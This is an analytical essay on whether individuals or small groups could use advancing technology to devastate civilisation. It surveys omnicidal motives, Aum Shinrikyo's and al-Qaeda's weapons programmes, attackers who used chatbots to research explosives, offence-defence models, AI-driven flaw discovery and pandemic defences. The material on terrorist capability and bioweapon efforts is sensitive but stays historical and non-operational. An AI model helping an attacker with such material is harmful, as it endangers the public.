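According to an old truism, terrorists want a large audience rather than a large number of deaths. Schmid (1997), in *Terrorism and the use of weapons of mass destruction*, warned that this might not be true of all terrorists, but the reasoning is sound for most causes. As Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?*, the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Similarly, a government that wants more territory needs that territory to still be worth ruling.

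The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to work out who remains. According to *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), anyone who deliberately causes human extinction must accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Torres sorts the possible culprits into five types: superintelligent machines, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors" (people with a private grudge or delusion). The first two are not misusers in the sense used here.

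Torres suspects that the idiosyncratic type has the most potential members. The main example is the two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 and then themselves. Torres thinks they would have pushed a doomsday button if one had been available. This is a guess, and Torres also supposes that they wanted to show their bullies who had the power. If so, the guess is doubtful, because the bullies would have died with everyone else.

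Most radical environmentalists are peaceful, and even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence, but ecoterrorists might conclude that the planet would be better off without people. Among religious terrorists, Torres worries most about those who believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. The shorter article adds negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to imply that killing everyone would be right, since the dead do not suffer.

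Torres found no notable group that had wanted both its own death and everybody else's. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves but attacked nobody. Apocalyptic groups that did attack people usually expected their own members to survive or be rewarded. It is also hard to predict a group's actions from its beliefs. In August 2016 Torres listed Islamic State among movements that had advocated something like the death of everyone, but in December argued that using such weapons would frustrate the group's plan to control the Middle East.

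Few people meet both of Torres's conditions, but Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation requires only 15 per cent of humanity to die. Someone who expects to survive with a chosen few, or who only wants to end industrial society, could be willing to cause that. Torres's revised scheme in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) sorts people by four goals: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to start an apocalyptic war, or to cause extinction. Achieving any of these could reach Bostrom's threshold.

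An attacker's goal also affects their choice of weapon. Torres expects a negative utilitarian to prefer self-copying nanorobots, which might kill everyone, to a weapon that would leave survivors suffering. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted industrial civilisation to collapse but humanity to survive, so he would have had reason to avoid such nanorobots.

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree with Bostrom about individuals, and think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. But they argue that a group is much more likely than an individual to be able to do it, and that nearly all the group's members would have to share the aim. Few ideologies could unite a group around that aim. The three candidates they describe are apocalyptic belief, extreme environmentalism and negative utilitarianism.

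One example is RISE, an environmentalist group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members. The plan collapsed in Chicago in 1972 after recruits informed the authorities. Groups can also become more extreme. In *On the Margins of Terrorist Propaganda*, Manuel Torres Soriano studied what the Mexican group ITS published between 2011 and 2020. The group began by opposing technology, and one of its first parcel bombs injured two university researchers. By the end of that period it had become a cult devoted to hatred of humanity, but it never had a weapon that could kill on a large scale.

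### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo probably came closer than any other private group to having everything a misuser needs. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. The money came from electronics businesses, restaurants and estates members signed over, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. A man who had done doctoral work in virology ran the biological programme.

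The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would avert, then one that only they would survive. He finally decided to hasten it. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from a project led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The cult's biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 appear to have harmed no one. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that it never obtained a dangerous strain, and that several later steps would probably have stopped it even if it had. One member fell into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. Asahara, the cult's leader, came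 to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which it released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks injured thousands of people and killed about 20, which is one sixty-millionth of Bostrom's threshold.

Experts draw opposite lessons from this record. Rosenau concluded in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that if a group with such money, staff and motivation failed, killing large numbers of people with germs may be far harder than many people had claimed. Danzig was more struck by the cult's persistence. It returned to biological weapons after every failure, and it shelved the work several times only because it feared the police, whose pursuit was "remarkably lax", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates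 Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). In Fox News' *Study*, Danzig compares such groups to someone playing Russian roulette, who hears click after click until a chamber turns out to be loaded.

Aum's failed programme can't settle this alone, because the first such programme might fail even if nineteen in twenty succeeded. The reasons it failed are more informative. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. Asahara changed direction on a whim, and his lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him. A better-run group might avoid these mistakes, but they may not have been bad luck. The beliefs that gave Aum its motive probably also made it worse at science, because people who believe their leader is a messiah find it hard to tell him that an experiment has failed.

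Al-Qaeda was more disciplined. After the attacks of September 2001, Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's inquiry into al-Qaeda's efforts to get weapons of mass destruction, and he later compiled a timeline of those efforts in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*. According to the Deccan Herald's summary of his report, al-Qaeda's leaders tried several routes at once and were willing to wait years for a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Mowatt-Larssen argues that they passed over smaller attacks they could easily have carried out. Al-Qaeda is therefore good evidence that a capable organisation may want to kill very many people, but poor evidence that anyone wants to end civilisation, because it hoped to govern the world's Muslims, who would have died too.

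### When motive and competence coincide

The sceptics have been right so far. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's Tokyo attack and the attacks of 2001, several senior politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would use such a weapon to cause mass casualties within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum's attacks, this had not happened. In a report that the Carnegie Endowment (2006) summarised, the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg complained that officials had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the threat. He added that no state was known to have helped a terrorist group obtain biological weapons.

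Sceptics explain this partly by arguing that few people have both the motive and the competence. Learning to do difficult laboratory work takes years of patience and cooperation with colleagues, and someone consumed by hatred or delusion is less likely to last that long. Those who finish usually have careers and families to lose.

Some people, such as Kaczynski, have had both the motive and the ability. The FBI concluded that a scientist in the US government's biodefence programme sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and some experts still doubt that he was responsible. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, the materials and a laboratory but killed only five people, though he may not have wanted to kill more.

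Suppose, as an invented example, that 8,000 people in the world are willing and one person in 100,000 has the skill. If willingness and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08. If willing people were ten times less likely than others to acquire the skill, it would be 0.008, so there would probably be nobody. Now suppose that better tools let one person in 1,000 do the work. The expected number rises a hundredfold, from 0.008 to 0.8. If the tools also remove the need for long training, willing people may be as likely as anyone else to be able, and the number rises to eight. Such tools therefore increase the number of people who are both willing and able in two ways, by making more people capable and by removing the years of training that kept out people with the motive.

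Kallenborn and Ackerman make a similar point about biotechnology, where each advance reduces the education and experience needed for a given piece of work. They still judge terrorism that destroys humanity extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, because terrorists' ambitions have so far vastly exceeded their abilities. Philippe van Nedervelde, a security expert interviewed in Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World*, looks further ahead and fears clever individuals with a violent grudge against humanity more than organisations such as al-Qaeda. Kallenborn and Ackerman find some reassurance in the need for a group to agree on its aim, but that need would not constrain someone able to act alone.

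Lone attackers are commonly vulnerable because they talk to other people. In 2014, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that other people usually knew about the attacker's grievance, beliefs or intentions beforehand. The longer an attacker prepares, the more time friends and relatives have to notice. If AI shortened the preparation, there would be less time for anyone to report it.

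Investigators said the attackers in two American bombings in 2025 had used AI chatbots to research explosives. On New Year's Day, a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel and shot himself, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only information already available on the internet. In May, a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injured four others. The FBI said another man had supplied much of the bomb material.

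Both attackers seem to have used AI as a search engine. The first already had military training, and the second had an accomplice. Neither killed anyone else. The Palm Springs case is more worrying because of its motive. Writings attributed to the bomber express a wish for all life to end so that suffering would stop. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or person that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. Two years later someone with a very similar philosophy built a bomb, though he used it on a single building.

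### What the quiet years can prove

No misuser has yet caused a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. To see how much this proves, suppose that the hazard rate, *h*, has stayed constant. The chance of *T* years without a catastrophe is then e^(−*hT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *hT* is about 3. A record of *T* quiet years therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above

3/T.

Twenty years without a catastrophe rule out rates above about 15 per cent a year. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent would take 300 such years, and even that rate would make a catastrophe more likely than not within a century.

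The bound is weaker still if people lacked the means for most of that time. If somebody has been able to cause a catastrophe for only five of the last twenty years, *T* is five and the bound is 60 per cent a year. If nobody has ever been able to, we can't infer anything from the absence of a catastrophe about what people would do with the means.

The same reasoning limits how dangerous each capable person can be. If *E* people had the means throughout, the record rules out only a yearly probability per person above 3/(*ET*). For 10,000 people over twenty years, that limit is one in 67,000, so each of them could be fifteen times as dangerous as Sotos assumed without contradicting the record. A million capable people over the same period would lower the limit to one in 6.7 million, well below his figure.

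The risk of extinction is also hard to judge from the past because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman note, nobody would be left to study a successful attempt. Survivors will always find that no attempt has succeeded, however great the danger was. This matters less for Bostrom's threshold, since a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave billions of people to study it.

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet on a smaller disaster. He had written in Project Syndicate that a few individuals, "via error or terror", could start a breakdown of society too fast for governments to stop. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, arguing among other things that people judge a disaster probable because they can easily imagine it. According to the Long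 Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, Rees would win if one act of bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident with similar effects) caused a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020.

COVID-19 had killed more than a million people by the autumn of 2020, but the outcome of the bet depends on where the virus came from. Pinker won if it spread naturally from animals, and Rees won if it escaped from a laboratory, which would count as bioerror. Scientists and governments still disagree about which happened. UnHerd reported in 2021 that the term had expired and the bet was unsettled. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would probably be the wrong result. Rees had "fervently hoped to lose", according to a 2021 article he co-wrote, quoted in Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID*.

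Even a win for Rees would be little evidence about the apocalyptic residual, because the bet covers both accidents and attacks. A laboratory leak would show that the effects of a small mistake can spread around the world and kill millions. That would support the premise that one act can be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it would not show that anyone wanted to cause one.

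## Whether defence keeps up with attack

People who want to cause a catastrophe and have the means can still fail, because others may stop the attack or limit its damage. Progress brings better vaccines, sensors and software as well as better weapons, so greater human capability does not necessarily increase the danger. The argument therefore depends on its fifth premise, that defence does not keep up with attack.

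### Why attackers might stay ahead

An attacker chooses the target, time and method, so defenders have to prepare for every possibility. Many attacks can also fail before one succeeds. Even a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts will probably let through at least one of a thousand.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos considers the objection that somebody would surely invent a defence soon. He answers that defenders might counter every attack and still never be safe. If living things are open to a million different attacks, and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years.

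A defence, whether a medicine or an "active shield" against self-copying machines, is also useless until people have it. After a biological attack, defenders must detect it, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Like attackers, they need every step to work. If they had a 90 per cent chance of completing each of these seven steps in time, they would complete all seven only 48 per cent of the time. Governments must also decide quickly and correctly to use the defences they have, so an attacker might target the people who make that decision.

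Sotos's example of a million attacks is an illustration, and it assumes that each defence works against only one attack. Many defences work against several, as clean water and filtered air do by protecting people even from microbes that nobody has identified. The difficulty of getting a remedy to everyone in time is a stronger reason to doubt that defence can keep up. But Sotos does not think defence is hopeless, and in his model a defence that is ready for use reduces *E*, the number of people able to end civilisation.

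### When both sides improve

Scholars of war often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. This suggests that the balance stays the same if both sides double their spending, so $6 million would beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change a great deal. In the cases they model, growing investment on both sides first favours attack and later favours defence.

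A wall that covers half a border is nearly useless because invaders can walk round it, but a wall twice as long covers the whole border and is far more than twice as effective. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both France and Germany had been able to spend twice as much, the war might well have gone better for the defenders.

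They model this as an invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Suppose there are ten points, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Suppose also that at most one unit can usefully fight at each point. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 units get through. If each has two or three, 1.2 units get through. With four units each, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero because the defender is strong enough everywhere.

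The same pattern appears when both sides search for flaws in software. An attacker gains from a zero-day, a flaw that the defenders have not found. If there are *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defenders find *D*, the attacker has on average *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days.

A simplified example makes the effect easier to see. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability *a*, and defenders fix whatever they find. The expected number of flaws open only to attackers is

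100*a*(1 − *a*).

The last column of the table shows what happens to an organisation that never installs the fixes. Attackers can use any flaw that either side has found, because publishing a fix also reveals where the flaw was.

| Chance of finding each flaw (*a*) | Flaws open only to attackers | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws if nobody installs the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9 per cent | 19 |
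| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9 per cent | 75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9 per cent | 99 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63 per cent | 100 |

On average, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. But the average is misleading if one flaw is enough for a catastrophe. Even when both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, attackers probably have at least one that defenders missed. To bring the chance of that down to 1 per cent, both sides would have to find about 99.99 per cent.

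The risk therefore depends heavily on how many flaws an attacker needs. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero-days in Windows. If an attack needs four flaws, the chance that attackers have enough at *a* = 0.99 is only about 2 per cent. Defences in several layers can thus make the risk much lower than the 63 per cent figure suggests.

The example also gives both sides equal ability, whereas a lone misuser is usually much weaker than all the defenders together. If defenders find 90 per cent of the flaws, leaving ten open, and one attacker finds 2 per cent, the attacker has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of the open flaws. A hundred such attackers searching independently would together find about nine of the ten, so a defence that usually stops a single attacker may still fail against a large number of them.

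### Where the flaw-finding model breaks down

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. With a correlation of *ρ* between their discoveries, the expected number of flaws in the example that attackers find and defenders miss becomes 100(1 − *ρ*)*a*(1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.99 and *ρ* = 0.9, the chance that there is at least one such flaw drops from 63 to about 9 per cent. Giving defenders the same tools as attackers can therefore be useful even if the tools are imperfect.

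The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is too favourable to the defender. Programmers change software constantly, and even a repair can introduce a flaw. If AI leads people to write much more code, defenders may have to search faster just to keep the number of unknown flaws from rising.

Some threats have no patch at all. Nobody can repair a city so that it withstands a nuclear explosion, and people who learn to recognise one kind of fraudulent message may still fall for the next. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

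- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and one gap is enough for some success.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. If ten interceptors meet ten missiles, two missiles get through on average. If a thousand meet a thousand, 200 do. The defender would need four interceptors for each missile to bring that average down to 1.6, and only so many interceptors can fly at once without getting in one another's way.

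This is a bad sign for defence against the cheap weapons a nanofactory might produce in huge numbers. Drones are more hopeful, because a defending drone can hover near the target and deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that very large defensive swarms would eventually win. They leave pathogen attacks to future work.

### The case that the balance rarely changes

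The writer Maxwell Tabarrok drew a more reassuring lesson from history. Computing power has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, so a lone criminal's phone can now do more than a large company's computers could then. Viruses and extortion have still remained a tolerable problem for computer users, though somebody told in 1970 about this change might have expected lone criminals to bring down the whole network. The cost of reading a human genome has also fallen enormously, without any visible increase in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's population that died in war each year varied widely but had almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to nuclear weapons.

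Tabarrok suggests two reasons for this stability. Attackers usually have something of their own to defend, so they also look for protection against any weapon they invent. Defenders also spend more when they have more to lose. In *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, he imagines that $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would respond by buying any protection that worked and cost less than the ships.

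Both reasons are sound for conflicts between states, but they apply less well to a misuser who has no territory and may not expect to survive. The navy in the example also has to know about the drones in time and find a protection that works. If the first loss is a catastrophe, nobody can adjust spending afterwards. Private buyers will also spend too little on pandemic protection, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

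Cullen O'Keefe replied to Tabarrok in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024). He was mainly concerned with a hostile AI, but most of his points also apply to people. He argues, for example, that war deaths do not measure how easy it is to attack. The defenders' advantage in the First World War made it long and bloody, and a quick conquest may kill fewer people. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* supports this with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As attack becomes easier, the states are worse off at first, but beyond some point they become better off again. The number of deaths could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed greatly.

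O'Keefe also points out that an attacker needs only a temporary advantage. Many conquered peoples never regained their independence, even after their conquerors' weapons stopped being decisive. Similarly, a few years in which one person could start an unstoppable plague would be long enough for a catastrophe.

A stable average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose an event that kills half of humanity happens on average once in a thousand years. Over the long run it adds 50 deaths per 100,000 people per year, but a 600-year record has a 55 per cent chance of containing no such event. O'Keefe sees a hint of this in Tabarrok's graph, where no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 but several in each century since have. One reader suggested to him a less worrying explanation, that wars have come to involve more of the world at once without becoming deadlier for the countries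 fighting them. Even the worst wars killed barely 1 per cent of humanity, so the record is weak evidence about events that would kill 15 per cent.

Tabarrok's history therefore gives fair reason to demand evidence from anyone who says a new technology will overturn the balance between states. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because high explosives and fast-firing guns have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill, even if they have not changed the death rate from war.

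Forecasters have often misjudged whether attack or defence would have the advantage, and they have erred in both directions. European governments before 1914 expected attackers to win quickly and did not foresee how much machine guns and barbed wire would favour the defence. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, concludes that attempts to forecast changes in the balance between attack and defence have often failed.

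### Whether technologies have a balance at all

An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that a technology's offence-defence balance depends on who is fighting, over what, and where, so it is wrong to speak of a single balance. In its example, an invader who wants half of a mountainous country may have to spend three times as much as the defender. If the invader wants the whole country, the defender's small population has to spread out, and the two sides might need to spend equally.

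The author then imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls against one neighbour. Another neighbour has contagious biological weapons but has never dared to use them, because the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would keep the disease from coming back, which makes an attack more likely. The author concludes that alliances and good institutions matter more for peace than inventions do, and that labelling a technology "defensive" does not make it safe to spread.

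According to the essay, much of this is less relevant to a lone terrorist, since it is clear who the attacker is. But the attacker's aims still matter for misuse. Killing a hundred people is much easier than killing 1.2 billion, and defenders can prevent a catastrophe without preventing every attack. They can also stop a small disaster from growing. Attackers can therefore have the advantage in small attacks even when defenders have it against catastrophic ones.

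Institutions can also shift the balance between attack and defence, even when the technology stays the same. A vaccine gives good protection in a country that can deliver it within a month and almost none in a country that can't deliver it. The balance for a given weapon therefore depends partly on choice, and neglect can make it worse without any new invention.

### Software in 2026

AI has already changed both attack and defence in computer security, so that field offers the best test of these theories. People who find a flaw usually report it, and it gets an entry in a public list called CVE. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that entries for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws, thinks that searching with AI accounts for most of what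 the company is seeing. The entries do not record whether AI found a flaw, so nobody can measure AI's share exactly.

Many different researchers and companies find security flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck credits only 442 flaws, about half a per cent of the year's total, to Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic uses its models to look for weaknesses.

Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of all known flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed steady. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar share for flaws found with AI. A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. This is encouraging, but a steady share of a doubled total still means twice as many exploited flaws. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recently discovered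 flaws.

Other counts suggest a smaller increase in real danger. Lichtenberg reports that the set of flaws needing urgent repair has not grown much. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's security researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 67 per cent more per month, while monthly disclosures doubled between January and August.

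These figures suggest that defenders have not yet reached the safe end of the flaw-finding table, where they would know nearly all the flaws in existing software. If they had, they could not have found twice as many flaws in one year unless programmers had added a great many new ones. Further progress in AI could therefore still help attackers for a time before it helps defenders.

But finding flaws may no longer be the main difficulty. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have a fix, rather than to a surge in zero-days. AI can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix changed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. VulnCheck found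 that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Organisations that install fixes late therefore belong in the table's last column, where every discovery makes them less safe. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a large share of companies are in this position. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many late patchers have escaped attack so far because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each additional attack cheaper.

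The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage can follow even when a fix already exists. Microsoft had repaired the flaw two months before the attack, but the program still spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, although its makers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. WannaCry is a small example of how a single act can spread around the world. The defence depended partly on luck, because one independent security expert, Marcus Hutchins, greatly limited the damage.

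In the other incident, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March and repaired most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Better technology alone would not have solved this, because Equifax had a security department and an earlier audit had already warned it about how it handled updates.

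Installing every fix at once is risky, because a hurried repair may break something. In November 2026, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures within about a week. The government and the companies found no evidence of an attack or of a link between the failures. But *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on repairs. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and some systems did not restart properly after the patching. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks have given a similar explanation for some of their own problems.

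Defenders who test a fix for weeks therefore risk an attack through the unrepaired flaw, while those who install it immediately may cause the outage they were trying to prevent. Microsoft's failure also showed how much depends on a few suppliers, since a defect in one company's update stopped email around the world. However, these systems were working again within hours or about a day, so the failures were far too short to threaten civilisation.

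Defenders do best when they find a weakness before anyone relies on the technology. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes such a case. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist future quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes that work about 18 billion billion times smaller.

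HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed it yet, so nothing had to be replaced. The result could have been much worse if an attacker had found the weakness after HAWK became a standard and kept it secret. Many criminal groups could afford such a search, at $100,000, once they have a comparable model. The case supports both sides of the argument, because AI made a new kind of attack cheap but defenders benefited by using it first.

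### Disease in 2026

A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but nobody can do this for human bodies. The Course Correct quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thinks future technology might change this. The main defences against a contagious disease are early detection, vaccines and other medicines, and barriers that stop people from infecting one another.

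COVID-19 vaccines were developed far faster than any earlier vaccine for a new disease, but even that speed may be too slow. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Researchers designed a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. Mass vaccination began in December, after the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people, and many poor countries waited much longer. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of developing vaccines within 100 days.

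An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only the few days spent designing the Covid-19 vaccine, because testing and production took nearly all the time. It could save much more time with an unfamiliar disease, since researchers had studied coronaviruses for years before 2020 and already knew which part of the virus to target. AI might also help with production or make trials more efficient, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether a vaccine works and is safe.

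Even a vaccine that is ready in 100 days might come too late. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that health officials notice an outbreak at 100 cases and that cases double every four days. In 100 days they would double 25 times, to 3.4 billion. (A real epidemic would slow down before that, as people became immune or stayed at home.) Detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier would reduce the figure by a factor of 32, to about 100 million. Slowing the spread so that cases doubled every ten days would leave only about 100,000 when the vaccine arrived. In this example, slowing the spread helps far more than detecting the outbreak earlier, and it makes the vaccine timetable workable.

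Detection still matters, because nobody will slow a disease they have not noticed. Doctors may take weeks to recognise a new illness, especially if infected people feel well at first. Laboratories can look for it sooner by sequencing the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. Broad sequencing can pick up microbes nobody was looking for, which helps against an engineered one. But someone has to pay for it through the years when it finds nothing, and act on a warning that may be false.

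Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, work without anyone having to identify the microbe. Suppose a respirator blocks 80 per cent of the germs its wearer would breathe in and 80 per cent of those the wearer would breathe out. A wearer is then a fifth as likely to catch the disease and, if infected, would infect a fifth as many people, so wearers contribute only 4 per cent as much to the spread as others do. If each case would otherwise lead to three more, the epidemic shrinks once about 70 per cent of people wear respirators consistently, or about 94 per cent if each case would lead to ten more. Real figures would be less favourable, because people take masks off to eat and sleep, and families infect one another at home.

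Barriers are the best answer to Sotos's million attacks, at least for airborne diseases. A defender who needs a separate vaccine for each possible microbe may never finish, but only a finite number of people need respirators and only a finite number of buildings need clean air. Barriers therefore make it much easier than medicines do to meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition, that the defender can cover every point. They would do little against a disease that spread through food or insects.

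People would also stay at home to avoid a very deadly disease. To kill 1.2 billion people, it might have to infect half of humanity and kill three in ten of those infected, and most people who could stay at home would do so long before then. Workers who supply food, water and electricity could not, and if they stopped working, many people might die without catching the disease. Protecting those workers first would take far fewer respirators than protecting everyone.

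They would need the respirators within days. If a factory started making them only when officials noticed the outbreak, the outbreak would keep doubling every four days during production, as it would during vaccine development. This defence therefore works only if someone has bought and stored the respirators in advance.

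## Whether the risk keeps rising or passes a peak

Richer societies can better afford protections such as stocks of respirators, so progress may eventually make people safer even if it first makes them more dangerous to one another. Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the yearly risk is higher than it used to be, whether it will keep rising, and whether a catastrophe is likely ever to happen. The answers can differ, because the yearly risk can rise for decades and still leave good odds of survival, and a catastrophe can be certain to happen eventually even if the yearly risk never stops falling.

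The yearly risk has almost certainly risen since 1900, when nobody had a weapon that could threaten the whole species. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than one chance in 870,000 a year of ending humanity. For human-made risks today, it uses an often-quoted figure from the economist Nicholas Stern of 0.1 per cent a year, at least 870 times as high. Stern's figure is closer to a convention than a measurement, and it covers every human cause. Nobody has a comparable figure for misuse alone, and that risk would still be zero if no misuser yet has the means to end humanity.

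Trammell and Aschenbrenner study existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. This is much worse than Bostrom's civilisational devastation, which billions of people could survive, but we can calculate the chance of ever suffering either in the same way.

### How yearly risks add up

Any constant yearly risk above zero makes catastrophe eventually certain, and a lower risk only delays it. At 0.01 per cent a year, the world has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000.

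The outcome is different if the rate falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and shrinks continuously by 2 per cent a year. The cumulative risk, *H*, never exceeds 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, so the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−0.5), about 61 per cent. Most of the risk falls in the first century. The chance of getting through that century without a catastrophe is 65 per cent, and a world that does so has a 93 per cent chance of never having one.

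Suppose instead that the rate starts at 1 per cent and falls just as quickly at first, but then more slowly, so that after *t* years it is 0.01/(1 + 0.02*t*). After 1,000 years it is below 0.05 per cent and still falling. Yet the chance of surviving is 58 per cent after a century, 22 per cent after 1,000 years and 7 per cent after 10,000, and it approaches zero over time. Humanity could therefore be unlikely to survive even if the risk had passed its peak.

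### Why faster progress might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a simple model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Each level may include dangerous abilities, such as engineering germs, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases. The cumulative risk is

H = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. In words, each stage adds its yearly risk multiplied by the years the world spends there. If the world in the 61 per cent example passed through the same stages twice as fast, it would spend half as long at each. *H* would fall to 0.25, and the chance of long-run survival would rise to 78 per cent.

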